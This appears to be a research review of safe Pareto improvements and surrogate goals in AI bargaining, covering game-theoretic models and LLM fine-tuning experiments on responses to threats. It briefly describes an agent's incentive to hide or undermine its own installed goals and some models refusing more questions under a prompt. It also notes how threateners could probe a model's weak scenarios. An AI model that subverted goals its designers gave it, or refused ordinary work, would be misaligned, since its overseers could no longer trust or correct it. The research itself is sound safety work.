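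No one has to plan this. Suppose different merchants give different instructions, and the more profitable instructions spread. Bandits who accept the SPI do better than those who don't, so coming unarmed becomes common. Then caravans that resist do better, and eventually the bandits do best by giving up robbery for farming. That is a good outcome with bandits, but Kovarik also considers replacing them with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If resistance drives the rangers away, they get 1 and the caravan gets −1, instead of 3 each.

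The result changes if the same parties meet indefinitely, because bandits can then accept the SPI and threaten to go back to guns if the caravans start resisting. If the merchant can see the bandits' choice before deciding how the caravans will respond, the bandits do best to refuse the SPI, because only real guns make the caravans give in. So an intervention that looks neutral for a single robbery can fail because the caravans resist more or because the bandits refuse it, depending on who moves first.

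### Delegates, commitments and reputation

Oesterheld agrees that the assumption matters. He says it would be a problem if he planned to use surrogate goals in twenty years and that plan changed many of his decisions in the meantime. But he thinks the problem is often avoidable. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the changed goals guide every later decision. An isolated interaction also leaves little opportunity to prepare.

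He also considers two parties who send lawyers to negotiate. Each party contracts to pay its lawyer only in proportion to results in the SPI's version of the game. Even if the lawyers know that their clients don't mind the substitute for conflict, they have reason to avoid it because it reduces their fees. For the same reason, a client can't persuade its lawyer never to give in.

In the final-offer game, A would pay its delegate as though every fight still reduced A's payoff by the original 0.1. A delegate that cares only about its fee then demands 0.85 even when fights do less damage, as long as B keeps its old acceptance rule. This helps prevent A from changing the demand later, but it is less effective at preventing A from choosing a more aggressive delegate. A delegate that personally ignores half the penalty for fighting will demand 0.875. Oesterheld acknowledges this problem but notes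 that a client might hire its usual lawyer, and that it may be hard to tell how aggressive a lawyer is. Kovarik suspects that people are better at picking hawkish lawyers than they realise, though he accepts that the pressure to do so is probably weaker for an event that happens only once.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that an agent should commit to not becoming more aggressive, and then keep that commitment. AI systems built to some designs would abandon it whenever that became profitable, which Shah takes as a reason not to build them that way. Reputation also matters, he argues, because bandits who know that one institution uses SPIs honestly can threaten it with toy guns and everyone else with real ones. That institution would then do better than its competitors, so selection would favour institutions that keep the commitment.

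Shah and Kovarik had different commitments in mind. Kovarik meant a promise to respond to unarmed demands the same way as to armed ones, which the merchant who makes every caravan resist has kept. Shah meant that the merchant should work out the best policy for a world where all demands are armed, then follow it even when bandits come unarmed. He thinks bandits should put down their guns only in return for this stronger commitment. Kovarik agrees that it would solve the problem but has no idea how anyone could make it. Once unarmed demands are common, a world without them might have had such a different history that it is unclear what this merchant would have done there.

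Shah's commitment is close to foreknowledge independence, and the exchange shows why that condition is hard to verify. Others can test whether a caravan treats two demands alike, but they can't observe what it would have decided if it hadn't foreseen the intervention. Records of how the caravans behaved before anybody had heard of SPIs would be a rough substitute, but they become less relevant as circumstances change.

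Kovarik's objection seems strongest where principals send out many representatives, compare their results and replace the timid ones. Shah's answer may still work there if outsiders can tell which principals have made their representatives tougher. Oesterheld's reply looks sufficient for a single dispute, or for an agent that changes its own goals once and bases every later decision on the changed goals. Kovarik himself thinks the stronger commitment is more realistic for an AI system powerful enough to have no serious rivals than for human institutions.

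### Whether each agent would choose to take part

An agent that maximises its own expected payoff might decline to take part in a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) for fear that offering to renegotiate would lead others to demand more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé address this worry in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, and the second is worth 1 to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to both. Each player may believe that the other's program will yield to one that always insists on its own slot. If both submit that insistent program, they don't meet. Each player made the best choice given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

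A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. It first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other and compares the improvements the two rules propose. If the proposals match, both programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise they act on their defaults. Here, if the defaults would result in no meeting, both rules might propose the third slot instead.

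DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that under a mild assumption, a player always finds some renegotiation version of its program at least as good as the original. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the player gets what it would have got with the original. If the proposals match, it gets at least that much. The result therefore holds however likely the player thinks each case is.

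The assumption is that nobody will punish renegotiation. If two programs don't renegotiate, each must respond to the other's renegotiation version exactly as it would to the default. That seems reasonable when both versions behave identically towards the responding program, since it gains nothing by distinguishing them. The proof shows only that renegotiating is no worse, so the players must also prefer to renegotiate when they are otherwise indifferent.

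If the programs matched only a single improvement, the players would still face the SPI selection problem. A more elaborate program therefore lets each player name a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. This construction underlies the guarantee that each player gets at least as much as it would from the efficient agreement it likes least. In the scheduling game, that minimum is 1 for each player, the same as the payoff from the third slot.

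Player 1 can safely widen its set in this way because the added outcomes give Player 2 no more than the larger of this minimum and what Player 2 would have got anyway, so Player 2 has no reason to demand more in response. If Player 1 also offered outcomes that were much better for Player 2, Player 2 might remove Player 1's favourites from its own set to secure those better outcomes. No stronger guarantee holds in general, because the players may have beliefs under which they never improve on the minimum.

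### Taking part without neutrality

These theorems explain why agents with given defaults would renegotiate. They don't show that agents choose the same defaults they would have chosen without renegotiation, and in the scheduling game the two sets of defaults can differ greatly.

Suppose Player 2 is going to insist on the second slot, but Player 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Player 2 will give way. Without renegotiation, insisting on the first slot is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to Player 1, and accepting the second is worth 1. Player 1 therefore accepts, getting 1 while Player 2 gets 3. With renegotiation, Player 1 expects every clash to end in the third slot, so insisting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Player 1 now insists and they clash. Each gets 1, which is the same as before for Player 1 but 2 less for Player 2.

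Player 2 can't recover the loss by submitting a program that refuses to renegotiate. Player 1 has chosen its program independently and insists on the first slot either way, so a refusal would leave them with no meeting. Each player is right to take part. Player 1 satisfies participation independence, but it would have given way had it known that Player 2 wouldn't renegotiate, so it violates foreknowledge independence. Someone who wants to preserve bargaining power therefore has good reason to ask for the stricter condition, even when everyone is willing to join.

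### Assumptions that need more work

Player 2's problem depends on both players submitting their programs at the same time. If Player 2 could first announce, visibly and irrevocably, that it would never renegotiate, Player 1 would give way and Player 2 would get 3. Agents that commit in sequence may therefore have reasons to opt out that the theorems don't cover. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument seems to hold without simultaneous commitments, but says this needs more careful checking. Advanced AI systems might also respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment, not only to the commitment itself.

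Macé and colleagues count commitments as simultaneous only if, besides being made at the same time, each agent either believes that its own choice is negligible evidence about what the others will choose or ignores such evidence. Two copies of the same AI system could hardly hold that belief.

The assumption about punishment is most doubtful for counterparts that opt out. Such an agent might decide how hard to bargain from a crude signal, such as whether its opponent uses SPIs, because it fears that others could exploit it if it read their programs in more detail. It might then demand more from any opponent that uses SPIs. DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw that Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the published algorithm. The algorithm offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so a counterpart risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer only if the counterpart doesn't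 do this appears to fix the flaw, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it does.

The theorems also assume that agents can verify how another agent's program would have responded to different programs. Without that ability, B can't be sure that A isn't demanding more because B agreed to take part. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether some SPIs can work without such precise checks. One possibility is to give an AI system a surrogate goal and delegate the bargaining to it entirely, so that its counterparts need to verify only the change of goal.

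## How far surrogate goals depart from neutrality

Surrogate goals are a good case for studying how neutral an intervention can be in practice, because researchers have modelled their effect on bargaining power and have begun to build them into language models. In an example from Baumann's post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay to prevent it, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she stays alive.

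Using A's devastating weapon leaves A 0.2 worse off and B 0.5 worse off than an ordinary war would, and the threat of it gives A terms of 0.85. Suppose B hands the bargaining to a delegate that minds A burning 0.2 of A's own wealth as much as B minds the weapon, and A threatens to burn the wealth instead. If talks fail, A ends up with 0.3 and the delegate values the result at −0.4, the same as with the weapon, so A's terms stay at 0.85. But B suffers only the ordinary war and gets 0.1. If talks fail 20% of the time, A still expects 0.74, and B expects 0.14 instead of 0.04.

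This works only because the delegate's goals differ from B's. B doesn't care about A's burnt wealth, so against B itself that threat would support terms of only 0.6, and A would go back to the weapon.

### Why exact neutrality isn't quite enough

In Baumann's terms, B's delegate is threatener-neutral if A loses 0.2 by carrying out the substitute threat, because threats are then exactly as attractive as before. The delegate is threatener-friendly if A loses only 0.1.

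A substitute that lowers A's payoff by 0.3 need not be hostile, because A can ignore it and threaten to use the weapon as before. As long as the agent responds to the original threats as it always did, a surrogate goal only gives the threatener an extra option, which can't make the threatener worse off. A change is hostile only if it does more than add an option, such as making the agent refuse more often when someone threatens its original goal.

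If neutrality is exact, so that burning wealth and using the weapon cost A the same and win the same concessions, A has no reason to choose the harmless threat. One way to break the tie, which *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* considers, is to make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. But some threateners may not notice or understand the surrogate goal, and they will make ordinary threats anyway. The agent will then refuse more often than its principal would have wanted, with real harm at stake.

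The other possibility is to make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the threatener. DiGiovanni defines a condition for this, based on earlier joint work with Mia Taylor, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Julian Stastny and Jesse Clifton. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. When α is only just above 1, DiGiovanni calls the policy simply concession-equivalent. The agent's preferences don't have to change, since a rule for responding to threats is enough. (Baumann uses α for the credibility of a threat, so "cost ratio" is a clearer name for DiGiovanni's α.)

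With a cost ratio of 1.05, A can get the same concessions by threatening to burn 0.19 as by threatening to use the weapon and lose 0.2, so A now prefers to threaten the surrogate goal. But A also loses slightly less if bargaining fails, which improves A's terms by half of the difference. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this could cause a "very small increase" in the threatener's demands, and calls the SPI approximate.

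The table shows the effect of larger ratios on A and B.

| Cost ratio | Surrogate threat costs A | A's terms | B expects, failure 20% | B expects, failure 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | – | 0.850 | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.850 | 0.140 | 0.148 |
| 1.05 | 0.19 | 0.855 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.870 | 0.124 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If bargaining fails 20% of the time, B gains even at a ratio of 2. If it fails only 5% of the time, B stops gaining at a ratio of about 1.36, because B concedes better terms in every settlement but benefits from the surrogate goal only when bargaining fails.

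A ratio well above 1 may be necessary if the threatener doubts that the surrogate goal is genuine. Suppose a threatener demands 10, the target gives in 40% of the time, and the threatener otherwise carries out the threat and loses 5 by doing so. The threat is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 to the threatener. Now suppose the threatener thinks there is a 10% chance that the target doesn't care about the surrogate goal and will never give in to protect it. The surrogate threat then works only 36% of the time, and it is worth 1 only if the threatener loses about 4.06 by carrying it out, which makes the ratio 5/4.06, or about 1.23. With a 25% chance, the ratio has to be 1.75. Above 75%, the threatener would prefer the original threat even if they lost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat.

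### When only the threatener knows its costs

A designer who knew the threatener's costs could set the ratio just above 1, a concession Baumann calls infinitesimal in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. But a threatener usually knows more than its target about how carrying out a threat would affect its own reputation or how third parties would react. The designer may then think the surrogate goal is the better target while the threatener still prefers the original one.

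*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this as a two-step game. The target either gives in, losing R to the threatener, or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat, in which case the target loses T and the threatener loses C, or do nothing, which leaves both at 0. If C is known to be positive, the threatener will do nothing, and the target can safely refuse.

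The threat becomes credible if carrying it out might benefit the threatener, perhaps by building a reputation for toughness. Only the threatener knows its payoff from carrying out the threat, which Baumann calls θ. The threatener goes through with the threat if θ is at least 0, so the target gives in when R is less than T times the probability that θ is at least 0.

Now add a surrogate goal that the threatener fully believes in. Carrying out a threat is worth θO to the threatener if it targets the original goal and θS if it targets the surrogate goal, and only the original threat harms the target. The threatener chooses the surrogate goal when θS is greater than θO. If threats are carried out with probability p, the surrogate goal saves the target on average

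p × T × P(θS > θO)

To find what this does to the terms, Baumann treats the demand as a bargaining problem. If the parties disagree, the target expects to lose αT and the threatener αC, where α is the threat's credibility, a number between 0 and 1. If the target instead hands over R, it gains αT − R compared with disagreement, and the threatener gains R + αC. The Nash solution makes these gains equal:

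R = α(T − C) / 2

Each unit by which the threat becomes cheaper to carry out therefore raises the target's payment by α/2. Since C is −θ, switching from the original goal to the surrogate raises the payment by α(θS − θO)/2. If θO is greater, the threatener keeps to the original goal and the payment doesn't change. The expected bargaining loss is therefore

α × E[(θS − θO)⁺] / 2

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as 0.

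In Baumann's example, θO follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and θS an independent normal distribution with mean µ and variance 1. Raising µ makes the surrogate goal friendlier to threateners. The difference θS − θO has mean µ and variance 2, so the surrogate goal deflects a fraction Φ(µ/√2) of threats, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected positive difference is

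µ × Φ(µ/√2) + e^(−µ²/4) / √π

The first columns of the table give the results of these formulas. The last two give the target's net gain if T is 10 and α is 0.5, for threats carried out 20% or 2% of the time.

| µ | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss | Net gain, p = 20% | Net gain, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10α | 0.43 | −0.002 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28α | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60α | 1.22 | −0.15 |
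| 2 | 92% | 1.03α | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50α | 1.21 | −0.56 |

When the threatener has private information, a surrogate goal shifts bargaining power towards it even if the surrogate and original goals are equally attractive targets on average. This is the case at µ = 0, where a designer might reasonably call the surrogate goal neutral, but it deflects only half of the threats and the target still loses 0.28α. The threatener gains because it knows which threat is easier to carry out and can choose that one each time.

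Each further improvement in deflection brings a larger loss than the last. Going from 50% to 76% adds a loss of 0.32α, while going from 92% to 98% adds 0.48α. The target does best with µ close to 2 when threats are carried out 20% of the time, but if they are carried out only 2% of the time, every value in the table leaves the target worse off than having no surrogate goal.

Baumann concludes that for some values of T, p and α, a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile however friendly or unfriendly it is. His example doesn't quite support this. If µ is low enough, the threatener uses the surrogate goal only when θS exceeds θO, and the difference is usually very small, so the bargaining loss shrinks faster than the benefit. At µ = −2 and p = 2%, the target gains about 0.003. But the surrogate goal deflects only 8% of threats, so in practice Baumann is right that it would hardly be worth the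 trouble.

The independence of θS and θO matters a great deal. Baumann's earlier post recommended choosing a surrogate goal whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal. Platinum spheres do badly by this standard, since better mining technology would make them easier to create without making murder any easier. He suggested a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate goal to each set of circumstances. If θS and θO had a correlation of 0.9, the typical difference between them would shrink by about two thirds. The target could then deflect 92% of threats with µ at about 0.63, and its bargaining loss would be 0.32α instead of 1.03α.

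The size of the loss is less certain than the formula suggests. Nash's solution assumes that both sides know the payoffs, but the model is about a payoff that only one side knows. A target that can't observe θS may not pay more when it rises. Baumann says the right disagreement point is debatable and that he is mainly interested in the qualitative behaviour. The model also keeps p fixed, though cheaper threats might attract more threateners. Its most useful result is that a threatener who can choose between two targets does at least as well as one who can't, and this result doesn't depend on Nash's solution.

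### When the threatener doubts the surrogate goal

A threatener may also be unsure about the target. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, models this separately, on the assumption that everyone knows how uncertain the estimates are. He combines how much the target cares about a goal, how cheap it is to attack and how third parties would respond into a single quantity, the goal's vulnerability. Let Xi be the threatener's estimate for the initial goal and Xs its estimate for the surrogate. If U(x) is the threatener's utility from threatening a goal with vulnerability x, it will choose the surrogate only if

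E[U(Xs)] > E[U(Xi)]

If the threatener knew both vulnerabilities exactly, a surrogate goal that was slightly more vulnerable would be enough. If U is linear, a surrogate goal that was slightly more vulnerable in expectation would also be enough. However, a cautious threatener will prefer a target it understands to one that is equally vulnerable on average but might turn out to be worthless.

Baumann's most striking example uses U(x) = 1 − 1/x. Under this function, threatening someone who is almost invulnerable is disastrous for the threatener, while very high vulnerability is little better than moderate vulnerability. He assumes that the estimates are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow normal distributions. This is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. If the logarithms have means µi and µs and variances σi² and σs², the threatener chooses the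 surrogate when

µs − σs²/2 > µi − σi²/2

Suppose the threatener knows the initial goal's vulnerability exactly, so σi² is 0, and the surrogate's log-variance is 1. Then µs must exceed µi by at least 0.5. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(µ + σ²/2), so the surrogate's expected vulnerability must be at least e^(0.5 + 0.5), or about 2.7, times that of the initial goal. With a log-variance of 1, the surrogate's vulnerability has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of its median.

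How vulnerable the surrogate has to be depends heavily on how uncertain the threatener is. The surrogate has to be 1.28 times as vulnerable at a log-variance of 0.25, and 7.4 times as vulnerable at a log-variance of 2.

It also depends on the threatener's attitude to risk. The table keeps the log-variance at 1 and compares that utility function with another family Baumann considers, U(x) = x^a.

| Threatener's utility | Required vulnerability of the surrogate, relative to the original |
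|---|---|
| x² | 0.61 |
| x | 1.00 |
| √x | 1.28 |
| x^a with a close to 0 | 1.65 |
| 1 − 1/x | 2.72 |

A threatener with utility x² likes the gamble and would choose the surrogate even if it were less vulnerable on average. Baumann says it's unclear whether real situations involve the utility functions that make the problem severe.

A surrogate goal that has to be 2.7 times as vulnerable doesn't necessarily make the target lose 2.7 times as much. The model doesn't specify how the target's losses depend on its vulnerability, as Baumann points out. It also doesn't address whether a designer can freely choose the threatener's beliefs. Baumann thinks designers can mostly influence µs, and σs² less so. If so, they would have to compensate for the threatener's doubts with extra vulnerability, though removing the doubts would be better.

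The doubts are hard to remove because a good surrogate goal should rarely affect behaviour. Baumann argues in a post on implementation that observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. People show that they care about survival by often taking trouble to avoid death, but an agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives no such evidence of its concern. It could use some resources to prove that concern, but this would be wasteful. AI systems might avoid both the doubt and the waste if others could reliably inspect their goals.

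The agent also has reason to undermine its own surrogate goal. Baumann acknowledges in his original post that it may want to hide the goal, remove it, or protect it with another surrogate. A threatener that expected the goal to disappear would go back to threatening the agent's original goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed a similar idea and rejected it because the resulting goals were not stable in this way. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, or value keeping them as an end in itself, though he isn't sure how one would implement this.

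Both of Baumann's models have a single target, but a threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on relatives who want her to live. Suppose Alice would pay 3 to prevent her death and two relatives would pay 2 each, so the threat could bring in 7. If all three adopt unrelated surrogate goals, a threat against Alice's surrogate goal brings in only 3, and the threatener will prefer to threaten her life. Baumann proposes that people with similar original goals choose similar surrogate goals, though they would have to find a way to coordinate. He notes that some might then pick a less common surrogate goal, hoping that fewer threats would affect them.

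### Building surrogate goals into language models

Oesterheld, Riché, Sondej and colleagues describe the first experiments in this area in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026). The researchers wanted a language model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. This is concession equivalence with a cost ratio of 1, so it leaves the threatener indifferent. They chose this target partly because it is more precise, and they expect that one could easily modify their methods to make the model resist ordinary threats a little more.

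The team used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, a restaurant owner, buy an entry in its business directory. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

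They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat burning money like an equally expensive ordinary threat.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asked a model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

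The three steps take place in separate conversations, so if the detection and translation are correct, the model that decides whether to give in sees only an ordinary threat. If it knew the threat was a substitute, it might resist more, because burning ScamCo's money doesn't harm David.

For each scenario, the team compared the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the intervention with the probability of giving in to the default threat before it. They squared the difference and averaged it across scenarios. They estimated each probability from 20 responses, so they had to correct for chance. Suppose a model gives in to the default threat 12 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 9 times. The squared difference is 0.0225, but chance alone would produce about 0.0257 on average. Subtracting this gives −0.0032, so an estimate can be negative even though a true squared difference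 can't.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the single prompt did much worse. The paper also measures several side effects.

| Measure | Single prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and default threats | Poor | Best | Close second |
| Responses to default threats | Changed | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
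| Resistance to pointless threats | Varies by model | Generally good | Good |
| Change in choices when money may burn without a threat | Just over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Scores on capability tests | Sometimes much lower | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The fourth row comes from 1,216 other scenarios, in which money might burn by accident or because someone, such as a performance artist, wants to burn it. Nobody is making a threat in these scenarios, so a model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave as it did before it was given the goal. The three-step procedure does best here because it leaves the original text unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat.

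GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus responded differently to the single prompt. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on capability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores didn't drop, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values.

The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step procedure is weaker than the ranking suggests. The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, so it is the only model that went through both methods. It doesn't provide a clean comparison, because it often refused to write the translated threat in the three-step procedure, which left usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The team also tested the fine-tuned models on about 30 scenarios that were not in the training data.

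All three models are several generations old. Newer ones would probably detect and translate threats more reliably, but they might also more readily recognise a surrogate threat as harmless, which would make separating the steps more important. Greater general ability hasn't yet solved the conceptual side of the problem. DiGiovanni reported in April 2026 that current models mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs even with substantial background material, though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

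### From matching responses to equal bargaining power

A close match between the model's responses to surrogate and ordinary threats is direct evidence for one part of neutrality. If both threats take the same resources to carry out and the model gives in to them equally often, a threatener who makes the same demand gets the same expected payoff from either. Few other proposals for reducing conflict have even this much evidence of neutrality.

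But small errors can decide which threat a threatener prefers, because without them a cost ratio of 1 leaves the threatener exactly indifferent. According to the paper, an average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points. In the earlier example, an ordinary threat demanded 10, cost 5 to carry out and worked 40% of the time, so it was worth 1. If the surrogate threat worked 37% of the time, it would be worth 0.55, and the threatener would choose the ordinary threat. The surrogate would need a cost ratio of about 1.17 to make up for those 3 points.

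Squaring the difference also hides its direction. A model that gives in 3 percentage points too often gets the same score as one that gives in 3 points too rarely, even though the first has made itself a more attractive target and the second has failed to deflect the threat. Errors in opposite directions also don't cancel out if the threatener can tell which situation it is in. Suppose the surrogate threat works 43% of the time in half of all situations and 37% of the time in the other half. The threatener uses it only in the first half and gains 0.45 each time, for the same reason that Baumann's threatener gained at µ = 0.

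An average can also hide a few large errors. A mean squared difference of 0.001 could come from a 3-point error in every scenario or from a 32-point error in one scenario out of a hundred. Someone choosing how to threaten the model would look for the scenario with the large error.

The experiment's scenarios specify the threat, the demand and the cost in advance, so no threatener could try both targets, raise its demand or probe for weak spots. The team included options to vary the tone of the threat and to have the threatener argue that burning money ought to matter to the target, but the published results don't use them. The experiment therefore can't show whether threateners would switch to burning money, or what terms they would get if they did. It also doesn't test whether anyone would choose a tougher model because of the surrogate goal.

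The equal costs are also an assumption. Outside the experiment, ScamCo might face a lawsuit for spreading rumours, while burning its own money could be legal, which would make the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. Or spreading rumours might earn ScamCo a fearsome reputation that burning money wouldn't. In Baumann's model, θS and θO represent such differences, and the experiment sets them to zero.

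The team also partly shaped the behaviour that the models had to match. In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to any threat, which made matching trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The team therefore wrote a detailed prompt that told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. The results show that a model can preserve this prompted behaviour, but not whether this baseline reflects the bargaining position of the person the model represents.

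Finally, the models could only give in or refuse. David might instead answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, but there is no obvious equivalent response to burning money. A real threat might also draw in a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect. For such cases, the team suggests measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each type of threat. That would be a more direct test of bargaining power, especially if the other agents could choose their own threats and demands.
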